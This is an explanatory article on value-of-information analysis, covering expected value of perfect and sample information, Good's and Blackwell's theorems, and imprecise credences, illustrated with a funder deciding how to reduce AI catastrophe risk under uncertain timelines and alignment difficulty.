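# Value-of-information analysis for AI timeline and risk forecasts

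## How a forecast gets its value from a decision

Value-of-information analysis is a method in decision theory for working out the value of learning something before making a choice. That value is the expected improvement in the outcome of the choice. Information that could not change what anyone does has no value in this sense, even if it is accurate and hard to obtain. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (Goda, 2016) lists medicine, environmental science and petroleum engineering among the fields that have applied the method.

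Value-of-information analysis has more recently been applied to forecasts about advanced AI. AI timelines are probability distributions over the date when AI reaches a stated level, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI then goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Alignment difficulty is how much work it takes to make advanced AI reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. All three affect what governments, companies and funders should do about the risk of catastrophe, and a forecast's value depends on the decision it is meant to inform.

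### The parts of a decision problem

A decision problem has actions, states, credences and payoffs. Actions are the decision-maker's options, and states are the ways the world might turn out, which the decision-maker cannot choose. A credence is the probability the decision-maker assigns to a state, and a payoff measures how good an action's result would be in a given state. The best action has the highest expected payoff, which is the average of its payoffs across the states, weighted by the credences.

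In an invented example, a charitable funder wants to lower the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. The funder can spend its budget now on existing researchers and projects, or it can build capacity by training people and setting up institutions to do more good later. If timelines are short, spending now cuts the risk by 10 percentage points and building capacity cuts it by only 2, because the new institutions arrive too late. If timelines are long, spending now cuts the risk by 4 points and building capacity cuts it by 12. The funder's credence in short timelines is 0.4.

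| | Short timelines (credence 0.4) | Long timelines (credence 0.6) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend now | 10 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Build capacity | 2 | 12 | 8.0 |

The last column is the average of each row's payoffs, weighted by the credences. Spending now gives 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 points, and building capacity gives 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 12 = 8.0. The funder should therefore build capacity, given its current credences.

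Points of risk are a convenient payoff here. When payoffs are sums of money, Goda and others have to assume that the decision-maker is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average sum. This assumption is unnecessary for a funder that just wants the overall probability of catastrophe to be as low as possible, because averaging the points gives that probability.

### Perfect information and the threshold

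Suppose that the funder could find out for certain, before committing the money, whether timelines are short. With probability 0.4 it would learn that they are, spend now and get 10 points. With probability 0.6 it would learn that they are long, build capacity and get 12. Before learning the answer, it can therefore expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 12 = 11.2 points. Without the information it expects 8.0. The difference, 3.2 points, is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI): the expected gain from learning the true state before deciding. In symbols, with *a* for the action, *θ* for the state and *u* for the payoff,

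$$\text{EVPI} = E_{\theta}\left[\max_a u(a,\theta)\right] - \max_a E_{\theta}\left[u(a,\theta)\right].$$

The two terms differ only in the position of the maximum. In the left term, the decision-maker sees the state before choosing an action, while in the right term they must choose a single action to use in every state.

A shorter calculation gives the same number. If timelines are long, the funder is already making the right choice and gains nothing from knowing it. If timelines are short, the funder switches and gains 8 points (10 instead of 2). The probability of short timelines is 0.4, so the whole expected benefit is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points.

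Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, define the same quantity in terms of losses to minimise instead of payoffs to maximise, and note that it is an upper bound on what any new information can be worth. Calculating the bound requires no knowledge of the forecaster, so this funder can refuse a study of AI timelines that would use up money that could otherwise buy 4 points of risk reduction, without asking how good the study is.

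Whether the funder should spend the money now or build capacity depends on *p*, its credence in short timelines. Spending now has an expected payoff of 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*), and building capacity has an expected payoff of 2*p* + 12(1 − *p*). The credence at which two actions have equal expected value is called the threshold probability, or break-even probability, and here it is 0.5. The funder should build capacity if *p* is below 0.5 and spend now if it is above.

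The threshold depends only on how many points each mistake loses. Spending now when timelines are long loses 8 points, and building capacity when they are short also loses 8, so the threshold is 8/(8 + 8), or 0.5. If wrongly spending now lost only 2 points, the threshold would be 2/(2 + 8), or 0.2, and the funder's present credence would be high enough to justify spending now.

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces meteorologists' version of this rule to the early twentieth century. Someone facing possible bad weather can pay a cost C for protection or risk a loss L. Protection costs C whatever the weather does, while going without it costs, on average, L multiplied by the probability of the event. Protection is therefore worth buying whenever that probability is above C/L.

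### What an imperfect forecast is worth

A forecaster with some track record can tell the funder whether they think timelines are "short" or "long", but not with certainty. Suppose the forecast is right 80% of the time when timelines are short and 80% of the time when they are long.

The forecast is "short" with probability 0.44, which is the sum of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 (timelines are short and the forecast is right) and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 (timelines are long and the forecast is wrong). The funder's credence in short timelines should then rise to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. That is above the threshold, so the funder spends now, with an expected payoff of about 8.4. The other 56% of the time, the forecast is "long", the credence falls to 0.08/0.56, or about 0.14, and the funder builds capacity, with an expected payoff of about 10.6. Averaged over both forecasts, the expected payoff is 9.6 points.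 Without the forecast it was 8.0, so the forecast is worth 1.6 points, half as much as perfect information.

This is the expected value of sample information (EVSI), the expected gain from a particular imperfect signal such as a study or a forecast. Writing *x* for the signal,

$$\text{EVSI} = E_{x}\left[\max_a E_{\theta\mid x}\left[u(a,\theta)\right]\right] - \max_a E_{\theta}\left[u(a,\theta)\right].$$

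Now suppose that the forecaster is right only 60% of the time.

| | Right 80% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a "short" forecast | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Credence in short timelines after "short" | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Credence in short timelines after "long" | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Expected payoff with the forecast | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| EVSI | 1.6 | 0 |

The weaker forecast is worth nothing. A "short" forecast raises the funder's credence in short timelines from 0.4 to exactly 0.5, where the two actions are equally good. A "long" forecast only makes the funder more confident in the action it would have taken anyway. The source is right 60% of the time, which is too little to outweigh the funder's prior credence of 0.6 in long timelines.

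In this example, a forecast that is right a fraction *q* of the time is worth 8*q* − 4.8 points once *q* is above 0.6. Raising a forecaster's accuracy from 50% to 60% gains the funder nothing, and each further percentage point of accuracy gains 0.08 points. *The Efficient Use of an Imperfect Forecast*, an early paper in the journal *Management Science*, values forecasts this way, writing the expected profit of the best strategy as a function of the probability that the forecast is correct.

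A forecast is worth buying if its EVSI exceeds its cost, with both measured in the same units. Jackson and colleagues call the difference the expected net benefit of sampling. If the money spent on the 80% forecast would otherwise have cut risk by half a point, the expected net benefit is 1.1 points.

### More than one unknown

Real decisions about AI depend on several unknowns at once. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the expected gain from learning one uncertain quantity exactly while the others stay uncertain. If *φ* is the quantity in question,

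$$\text{EVPPI}(\varphi) = E_{\varphi}\left[\max_a E_{\theta\mid\varphi}\left[u(a,\theta)\right]\right] - \max_a E_{\theta}\left[u(a,\theta)\right].$$

To see how it differs from EVPI, suppose the funder is also unsure whether alignment is easy or hard. Each is equally likely, independently of timelines, and the difference matters only if timelines are long. If alignment is easy, existing projects do well and new institutions add less. If it is hard, existing projects achieve nothing and new institutions add more. The payoffs for long timelines still average 4 and 12.

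| | Short timelines | Long timelines, alignment easy | Long timelines, alignment hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend now | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Build capacity | 2 | 6 | 18 |

Learning the timelines alone is still worth 3.2 points, but that figure is now an EVPPI. Someone who learned both facts would spend now in the first two columns and build capacity in the third. This would yield an expected 11.8 points, so the EVPI is 3.8 points. Learning only whether alignment is easy or hard would be worth 2.2 points.

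The two partial values add up to 5.4, which is more than the value of knowing everything, because the two facts would prevent some of the same mistakes. Once the funder knows the timelines, learning about alignment adds only 0.6 on average. Adding the EVPPIs of different research topics can therefore overstate their combined value. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (2019) notes that the EVSI of a study cannot exceed the EVPPI of the quantities it informs, so each EVPPI is still a ceiling on the value of a study of that topic. These values can be calculated by hand when there are only a few states, but larger models need simulation.

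### Where the method came from

The method developed in American business and engineering schools around 1960. Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, trace its principles through Robert Schlaifer's 1959 textbook on statistics for business decisions and the more mathematical *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), by Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa. Jackson and colleagues credit the 1961 book with first setting out the value of information in detail, while Goda credits Ronald Howard of Stanford with introducing the concept. In a 1966 paper, Howard considered a company bidding for a contract and asked how much it should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest competing bid. Smith and von Winterfeldt say he also named the wider field "decision analysis" that year.

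Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalled teaching the standard problem to business students as a tree with four moves. The decision-maker chooses an experiment, chance determines the result, the decision-maker chooses a final act, and the true state is then revealed. The funder's problem has the same structure. The funder decides whether to buy the forecast, receives it, commits the money, and finds out when AGI arrives. EVSI is the difference in expected value between the best path that begins with the experiment and the best path that skips it.

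Each chance move in the tree needs a probability, and statisticians at the time disagreed about what could count as one. Most of Raiffa's colleagues at Columbia accepted only long-run frequencies, which would have ruled out a credence such as the funder's 0.4, because there is no long run of AGI arrivals to count. Raiffa and Schlaifer thought expert judgement would do, and they and their students collected it from design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. The experts cooperated, but they were overconfident. The ranges that should have captured half of the true values captured about a third. Raiffa quotes the statistician Jimmy Savage's reply to people who objected to using such judgements: "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void."

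Value-of-information analysis for AI has the same weakness. Every number in the funder's example depends on an estimated credence and four estimated payoffs, so errors in those estimates also affect the calculated value of information.

### Accuracy is not value

In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguishes three ways a forecast can be good: consistency, which is how well it matches what the forecaster really believes; quality, which is how well it matches what happens; and value, which is the benefit decision-makers get by using it. People who grade AI forecasters mostly measure quality, although the funder is paying for value.

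A forecaster who is always wrong can be more valuable than one who is usually right. Doswell and Brooks, in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, imagine a weather service that is always wrong, predicting rain before every dry day. An intelligent user would find it very valuable, because they could prepare for the opposite. In the funder's case, a timelines forecaster who was wrong every time would be worth the full 3.2 points if the funder knew their record, while one who was right 60% of the time would be worth nothing.

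Doswell and Brooks admit that this example is contrived, but they also give a more ordinary one. A forecaster can catch a larger share of events by predicting them more often, but this also produces more false alarms. Suppose that the funder's 80% forecaster starts predicting short timelines more often to avoid missing them. It now catches 90% of the short-timeline cases but gives a false alarm in 35% of the long ones. Although it catches more cases, its value to the funder falls from 1.6 points to 1.2.

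The 60% forecast does contain information. It cuts the funder's expected squared error about timelines by roughly 4%, and someone who only wanted a good estimate would want it. Jackson and colleagues treat estimation as a decision problem in which the loss is the squared error and the EVPI equals the variance. Under that loss, any reduction in uncertainty has value. But the forecast has no value to a funder who has two options and would choose the same one with or without it.

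A theorem in *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) makes the relation more exact. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much an observation reduces uncertainty about something else on average. If no mistake can cost more than some maximum loss, an observation is worth at most

$$\text{maximum loss} \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{mutual information}},$$

with the information measured in natural-logarithm units. The funder's largest possible mistake costs 8 points. For the 80% forecast the formula gives a ceiling of about 2.4 points, against a true value of 1.6. For the 60% forecast it gives about 0.8, against a true value of zero. The theorem works in one direction only. A forecast with very little information in it cannot be worth much, but a highly informative forecast may still be worth nothing.

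Choosing a better score does not solve this problem. Richardson compares two standard scores for the same set of European weather forecasts. The forecasts keep more than 40% of the possible skill through the tenth day on one score, but have no skill after the eighth day on the other. Neither score can settle whether the forecasts are useful, because usefulness varies with the user. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* argues that forecasts should be evaluated more closely in terms of decisions, and criticizes the standard textbooks on economic forecasting for hardly mentioning the idea.

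### Value depends on what the decision-maker can do

Canessa, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues (2015) wrote *When do we need more data?* for ecologists deciding whether to study a threatened species further or manage it now. They list current knowledge and the quality of the new information among the factors that determine the information's value. That value also depends on the expected results of the available actions, which are easy to overlook when the forecast itself is more interesting.

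A hailstorm can ruin a farmer's crop, but Doswell and Brooks point out that warnings of severe thunderstorms generally came less than an hour ahead, which left no time to save the crop. The farmer could buy insurance, but for that decision the long-run frequency of hail matters more than tonight's forecast. A funder that has already committed its budget is in a similar position. It has only one action left, so the EVPI is zero however high the stakes are.

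Adding an action can raise or lower the value of a forecast. Suppose someone designs an emergency programme for the funder that would cut risk by 14 points if timelines are short and do nothing if they are long. At a credence of 0.4 in short timelines, its expected payoff is 5.6, the lowest of the three options, so the funder would not choose it without a forecast. Adding it still raises the EVPI from 3.2 to 4.8 and the value of the 80% forecast from 1.6 to 2.4, because the funder would now choose the programme after a forecast of "short" and expect a larger cut in risk.

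Suppose instead that the new option is robust and cuts risk by 9 points whatever the timelines. The funder should take it at once, since 9 is more than 8. The EVPI then drops to 2.2, and the 80% forecast is worth only about 0.9. The funder is better off and has less reason to buy forecasts. In a debate about AI policy, someone who believes a good robust option exists will reasonably value timeline forecasts less than someone who does not, even if they agree about everything else.

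*Making Information More Valuable* (2022) gives a general condition based on the expected payoff of the best action, plotted against the decision-maker's credence. A change to the decision makes information more valuable if and only if it makes this curve more convex, which here means more sharply bent. For the funder, the curve is a V that falls as credence in short timelines rises to 0.5 and climbs after that. The emergency programme steepens the right arm of the V, while the robust option replaces the bottom with a flat line.

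Nobody can therefore value a forecast without knowing who will use it. In *Forecasting and Decision Theory*, Granger and Machina include the decision-maker's preferences, opportunities and constraints in any evaluation of a forecast used for planning. A timelines forecast may be excellent research, but it has no EVSI until someone specifies a decision it could inform.

### Near the threshold, with something at stake

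The funder's credence of 0.4 is fairly close to its threshold of 0.5. A different credence with the same payoffs would change the values a good deal.

| Credence in short timelines | EVPI | Value of the 80% forecast | Value of the 60% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The figures fall in the same way above 0.5, so every kind of information is worth most to a funder who is exactly undecided. A funder with a credence of 0.1 would still gain a little from certainty, but a forecast that is right 80% of the time could not change that funder's decision.

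*Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* finds the same pattern in a model of hepatitis C screening. When the disease is clearly rare, the best policy is neither to screen nor to collect data, and when it is common, to screen without collecting data. Collecting data is worthwhile in between, when the estimated prevalence is fairly uncertain and close to the point at which screening breaks even.

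Richardson calculated the value of five-day rain forecasts from the winter of 2001–02 for users with different ratios of cost to loss. Users with a ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value that perfect forecasts would have given them. Users with a ratio above 0.6 or below 0.2 got no value. The users who benefited had ratios near the usual frequency of rain.

A user's threshold for acting can be far below 50%. The cost-loss ratios that Richardson collects from earlier studies are mostly low, such as about 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads, so even a small probability of trouble can change what these users decide. Richardson's forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, scored only 0.06 out of 1 on a measure that averages over every possible user, but to users with very low ratios they were worth up to about 60% of perfect information. Similarly,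 a government that thinks an AI catastrophe unlikely may still be close to its threshold if the precaution it is considering costs little compared with the harm.

Higher stakes raise the value of information only when they widen the differences between the actions' payoffs. Doubling every payoff in the funder's table doubles the EVPI to 6.4 and leaves the threshold at 0.5. Adding 20 points to every original payoff makes the decision sound much more important but changes neither the EVPI nor the threshold, because choosing the wrong action still loses 8 points, whichever action that is.

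## When free information helps a single decision-maker

None of the forecasts in the funder's example had a negative value, and the worst was worth nothing. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved the general result that someone who maximises expected utility (expected payoff, measured on the decision-maker's own scale of preferences) never lowers it by taking free information before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, who asked why people prefer probabilities based on more data.

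The theorem fails when some of its assumptions are false. For AI risk, the most doubtful assumption is that the decision-maker assigns a single probability to each state.

### Good's proof

Let *a*\* be the best action without any information. Suppose the funder sees a signal *x* and then picks the best action in the light of it. It could still pick *a*\*, so the action it does pick must be at least as good, given what it now believes:

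$$\max_a E_{\theta\mid x}\left[u(a,\theta)\right] \;\ge\; E_{\theta\mid x}\left[u(a^*,\theta)\right] \quad \text{for every } x.$$

We now average both sides over the possible signals, weighting each signal by its probability. The left side becomes the expected payoff of looking first. The right side becomes the expected payoff of choosing *a*\* straight away, because the updated credences average out to the original ones. The EVSI is the left side minus the right, so it cannot be negative. It is positive if at least one possible signal would make another action strictly better than *a*\*.

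Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the inequality with taxes. A government that wants to maximise its citizens' total income does at least as well by choosing the best tax regime for each part of the country as by imposing one regime on the whole country. In this analogy, each part of the country corresponds to one signal.

The theorem's guarantee applies only to the average outcome. The 80% forecast is worth 1.6 points to the funder on average, but about one time in eight it is wrongly "short" and leads the funder to the worse action.

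### What the proof takes for granted

Good's theorem assumes a decision-maker who has one precise credence for each state, updates it by Bayes' rule and then maximises expected utility. The information must be free, and obtaining it must affect only the decision-maker's own beliefs. Ahmed and Salow count time and lost opportunities as costs, so the theorem does not cover a government that has to postpone a decision while it waits for a forecast. It also does not cover a funder whose published forecast of short timelines attracts investment that shortens them further, or prompts a rival to move first.

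Decision-makers must also be sure in advance that they will update correctly. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth drops this requirement and argues that rationality can then require people to turn down free, relevant information. Suppose a forecaster is right only 55% of the time. A forecast of "short" should raise the funder's credence from 0.4 to about 0.45, which is still below the threshold, so the forecast is worth nothing. But a funder that panics at the word "short" and spends now loses 0.4 points on average. If the funder thinks there is even a small chance that it will panic, it should prefer not to hear the forecast.

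Free information can also leave people worse off when they cannot tell exactly what they have learned. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position either way, so if it points at 53, they learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. They are offered two bets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the position is odd and the other if it is even. Without looking, they give odd and even a probability of one half each and buy neither bet. If they glance when the hand is at 53, two of the three positions they think possible are even, so they buy the "even" bet and lose. They lose 60 cents in this way wherever the hand points, and they know this before they look.

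The example works only if the observer cannot tell which three positions the glance left open, because an observer who could would infer the middle one. Ahmed and Salow consider the objection that people can always tell what their evidence is, and reply that this is far from obvious and that a supposed platitude should not depend on it. The example also requires the observer to spread credence fairly evenly over the three positions. With 0.8 on the true position and 0.1 on each neighbour, looking leads to the winning bet. Uncertainty about what the evidence is does not arise for a written forecast with a number in it, because readers know exactly what the forecaster said, but it may arise for an impression formed by watching a new AI model at work.

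Ahmed and Salow replace Good's advice with a weaker rule that a decision-maker should make their action depend on the answer to a question. A plan that matches the best action to each answer is always at least as good as one fixed action. Learning the answer before acting is wise only if it leads the decision-maker to carry out such a plan, which neither the panicking funder nor the clock-watcher would do.

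### Ranking two sources for every user

Good's theorem compares having a source with having none, and a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951 extends the comparison to two sources. A source B is a garbling of a source A if someone could produce B's reports by adding random noise to A's, without knowing anything more about the state. Blackwell showed that A is worth at least as much as B to every expected-utility maximiser, whatever their credences and payoffs, if and only if B is a garbling of A. It is easy to prove that A is worth at least as much if B is a garbling of A, because anyone who has A can add the noise themselves and then act as they would have with B.

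The 60% forecaster is a garbling of the 80% forecaster, because reversing a random third of the 80% forecaster's reports produces a forecast that is right 60% of the time. Nobody should therefore prefer the 60% forecaster. Receiving no information is a garbling of every source, so Good's theorem is a special case of Blackwell's.

Most pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. The keener forecaster catches more short-timeline cases than the 80% forecaster but gives more false alarms, and neither is a garbling of the other. At the funder's credence of 0.4, the 80% forecaster is worth more. If the funder's credence were 0.7 and the payoffs were the same, the 80% forecaster would be worth 0.8 points and the keener one 1.0. A single ranking of AI forecasters can therefore suit every reader only if each forecaster is a garbling of the one above it.

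### A little information can be worth nothing

Even when two sources can be ranked, the ranking doesn't show how much more the better one is worth. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of a small amount of information is zero. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* concludes from this result that any useful information must bring increasing returns over some range, because free information never has negative value.

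The funder's forecaster is an extreme case, worth nothing until its accuracy passes 60%. The effect is milder when the best choice changes gradually with the decision-maker's credence. For example, someone with a credence of 0.5 in short timelines might want to minimise the expected squared error of that estimate, which is initially 0.25. A forecaster who is right 51% of the time reduces the error by 0.0001, while one who is right 60% of the time has ten times the edge over chance and reduces it by 0.01, a hundred times as much.

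One exception is a funder that is exactly undecided, which gains 0.08 points from the first percentage point of accuracy above chance because any signal breaks the tie. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* identifies a property of the source alone that makes the marginal value zero whatever the decision-maker's preferences.

The result also depends on how one measures the amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that one natural measure makes the value of information concave throughout, so that marginal returns never increase, while another almost never does. In the squared-error example, mutual information also grows about a hundredfold between 51% and 60% accuracy, so the benefit per unit of mutual information hardly changes. The flat stretch still matters to someone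 buying forecasts, because a small pilot study may be worth nothing even where a large study would repay its cost. A low calculated value for the pilot therefore does not rule out the larger study.

### Credences that are ranges

So far the funder has had a precise credence of 0.4, but it may have no good reason to prefer 0.4 to 0.3 or 0.6. Theories of imprecise probability represent this with a set of probabilities, here every value from 0.3 to 0.6. Expected payoffs then range from 5.8 to 7.6 points for spending now and from 6.0 to 9.0 for building capacity. The threshold of 0.5 lies inside the set, so maximising expected payoff no longer settles the choice, and the funder needs another rule.

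- Worst-case expected utility, also called Γ-maximin, selects the action whose lowest expected payoff is highest. Building capacity wins by 6.0 to 5.8.
- E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed, permits any action that is best under at least one credence in the set. It permits both.
- Maximality, associated with the statistician Peter Walley, permits an action unless some single alternative is better under every credence in the set. It also permits both.

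A compromise that cuts risk by 6.8 points whatever the timelines makes all three rules disagree.

| | Range of expected payoffs | Worst-case rule | E-admissibility | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend now | 5.8 to 7.6 | Rejects | Permits | Permits |
| Build capacity | 6.0 to 9.0 | Rejects | Permits | Permits |
| Compromise | 6.8 | Selects | Rejects | Permits |

The compromise has the best worst case. It is not the best action at any credence, because the better of the other two always yields at least 7.0, so it is not E-admissible. But spending now beats it only at credences above about 0.47, and building capacity beats it only below 0.52. Neither beats it across the whole set of credences, so it is permissible under maximality.

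### How learning can widen a range

Free information can harm a decision-maker who has a set of credences rather than a single one. Suppose a bet costs 0.4 and pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads. Let *E* be an unrelated event the bettor knows nothing about, so its probability *e* could be anything from 0 to 1. Before deciding, the bettor can find out for free whether the coin "matches" *E*, meaning that either the coin landed heads and *E* happened, or it landed tails and *E* did not.

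The probability of a match is ½*e* + ½(1 − *e*), which is one half whatever *e* is. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{match}) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}e}{\tfrac{1}{2}} = e, \qquad P(\text{heads}\mid\text{no match}) = 1-e.$$

Before the answer arrives, the probability of heads is exactly 0.5 and the bet has an expected profit of 0.1. Afterwards, whatever the answer, the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. At the worst of these probabilities the bettor is sure to lose the 0.4, so a bettor who decides by the worst case refuses the bet and makes nothing. Foreseeing this, they would pay up to 0.1 not to learn the answer.

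Statisticians call it dilation when evidence widens the range of probabilities, whatever that evidence turns out to be. Wasserman and Seidenfeld's *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994) describes dilation as a uniform loss of precision and notes that it conflicts with Ramsey and Good's result.

A forecaster of unknown reliability has the same effect as the coin. Let *E* be the event that the forecaster is right. A forecast of "short" then means either that timelines are short and the forecaster is right, or that timelines are long and the forecaster is wrong. Suppose the funder's credence in short timelines is exactly 0.4, but the forecaster could be anything from always wrong to always right. After either forecast, the funder's credence in short timelines could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A worst-case chooser then compares the lowest payoff of each action, 4 for spending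 now and 2 for building capacity, and spends now. Without the forecast, it would have built capacity, for an expected 8.0 points, whereas spending now after either forecast yields an expected 6.4. Listening therefore lowers the funder's expected payoff by 1.6 points, exactly as much as the 80% forecaster would raise it.

### Whether the decision rule is to blame

For any single value of *e*, learning whether the coin matches is worth between 0 and 0.2 to the bettor, as Good's theorem requires. The loss appears only when the bettor applies the worst-case rule to the whole set after learning the answer.

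One remedy is to ignore the answer. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that people whose uncertainty is a set of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what they want to predict, and that doing so avoids dilation. Committing to a plan gives the same protection. A bettor who resolves in advance to buy the bet whatever the answer has an expected profit of 0.1 at every value of *e*. The plans open to someone who will receive a signal include all the plans that disregard it, so

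$$\max_{\text{plans}}\,\min_{p}\,E_p\left[u\right] \;\ge\; \max_{\text{fixed actions}}\,\min_{p}\,E_p\left[u\right],$$

where *p* ranges over the set of credences. Good's conclusion therefore holds even under the worst-case rule, provided that people can bind themselves. The trouble is that when the answer arrives, the same rule favours breaking the plan.

Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, examine the conflict between two appealing ideas, that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational and that rational people may have imprecise beliefs. They find that Good's theorem does not extend to imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision rules, and they prefer rules that permit people to avoid free evidence to rules that require them to avoid it. In the coin example, the worst-case rule forbids a bettor who has heard the answer from buying the bet. E-admissibility and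 maximality still allow the purchase, and a bettor who makes it loses nothing by listening.

Other defenders of imprecise probability don't consider dilation itself irrational. Unless *e* is exactly one half, a match is evidence about the coin, but the bettor doesn't know which outcome it favors. A range from 0 to 1 then accurately states what they know, and their reluctance to bet is caution. This argument supports the wide range better than it supports paying to avoid the answer. Under every credence in the set, someone who pays to avoid the answer and then bets does worse than someone who hears the answer and bets anyway.

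### The value of information as a range

A funder with a set of credences can still calculate the value of information for each one. For credences from 0.3 to 0.6, the EVPI ranges from 2.4 to 4.0 points and the value of the 80% forecast ranges from 0.8 to 2.4 points. The highest values occur at the threshold of 0.5, so checking only the two ends of the set would miss them.

If the forecast costs less than 0.8 points, buying it is best under every credence, and all three rules favour the purchase. Between 0.8 and 2.4 points, E-admissibility permits the funder to buy or refuse, and above 2.4 it rules out buying. Maximality permits the purchase at any price up to 3.2 points, because below that price no single alternative is better under every credence.

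The worst-case rule yields one number instead of a range. The funder's lowest expected payoff is 9.2 with the 80% forecast and 6.0 without it, so the forecast is worth 3.2 points. A value calculated this way can fall above or below the range that the individual credences give.

| | Under each credence separately | Worst-case rule, choosing after the signal | Worst-case rule, committed to a plan |
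|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the coin matches | 0 to 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Forecaster of unknown reliability, credence 0.4 | 0 to 3.2 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 80% forecaster, credence 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The 80% forecaster helps because the funder knows how reliable the forecasts are. A forecast of "short" raises the range to between 0.63 and 0.86, and "long" lowers it to between 0.10 and 0.27. Each range lies entirely on one side of the threshold, so the funder knows what to do. Dilation cannot happen when there are only two states and the source's reliability is known, because each signal shifts the whole range in one direction.

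Rough knowledge of a forecaster's track record may be enough to justify listening. Suppose the funder's credence is 0.4 and it knows only that the forecaster is right between 60% and 90% of the time. The forecast is then worth between 0 and 2.4 points, and even a funder who judges options by their worst case loses nothing by listening.

### Probabilities of AI catastrophe

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that forecasters of extinction from AI have no such track record and cannot get one. They also have no past cases to count, because no earlier event is similar enough. Asteroid researchers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones, but the course of AI depends on technology and governance, for which no comparable physical model exists. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and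 experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

Success at predicting ordinary events would not show that a forecaster can judge tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But the two differ on so few events, and by so little, that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of beating the second on the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, and about a trillion on the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

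Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these forecasts in public policy. They argue that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that an unexplained guess does not provide one. They accept that the forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, which would include a charitable funder. They are more hopeful about forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build a track record, but choosing milestones that matter is difficult. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but defined parity by performance on graduate exams, which Narayanan and Kapoor think reveals little about AI's effects in the world.

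This is a complaint about EVSI. The EVPI of the extinction risk could still be enormous, because the case for restricting AI development depends on how large that risk is, but no source is known to be reliable enough to capture any of that value. Narayanan and Kapoor would have governments choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A government that considers only such policies has no use for a risk forecast, but it also gives up every policy that is worthwhile only if the risk is substantial. A government can sometimes decide despite a wide range of estimates. If a precaution is worth taking at any risk above one in a million, a government can adopt it without settling whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%.

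Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the essay objected that this claim is subject to the same uncertainty. Another pointed out that policymakers need to know how much an intervention would change the risk, which they can't learn from a single probability of doom. This is a serious problem for value-of-information analysis, which needs a payoff for every action in every state.

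The legal scholar Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that governments have long regulated risks they could not quantify, such as climate change and pandemics. He recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Unlike worst-case expected utility, maximin uses no probabilities. In the funder's original table, it selects spending now because the lowest payoff is 4, compared with 2 for the alternative. It makes this choice however unlikely short timelines are. A fallible forecast cannot change those lowest payoffs, so under maximin evidence has value only if it rules out a state completely. Maximin also gives no clear answer if restrictions could lead to catastrophe too. Tokson reserves the rule for cases where the risk of catastrophe is "nontrivial", but identifying those cases requires estimating a probability.

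Tokson thinks people can make such estimates. He breaks extinction by AI into steps (very capable AI, a failure to align it, and the extinction of a less capable species) and finds precedents for each, such as the native animals that invasive species have wiped out. Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the overall risk. The precedents are a reasonable place to start, but multiplication compounds the uncertainty. If each of the three probabilities is between 0.2 and 0.8, their product is between 0.008 and 0.512.

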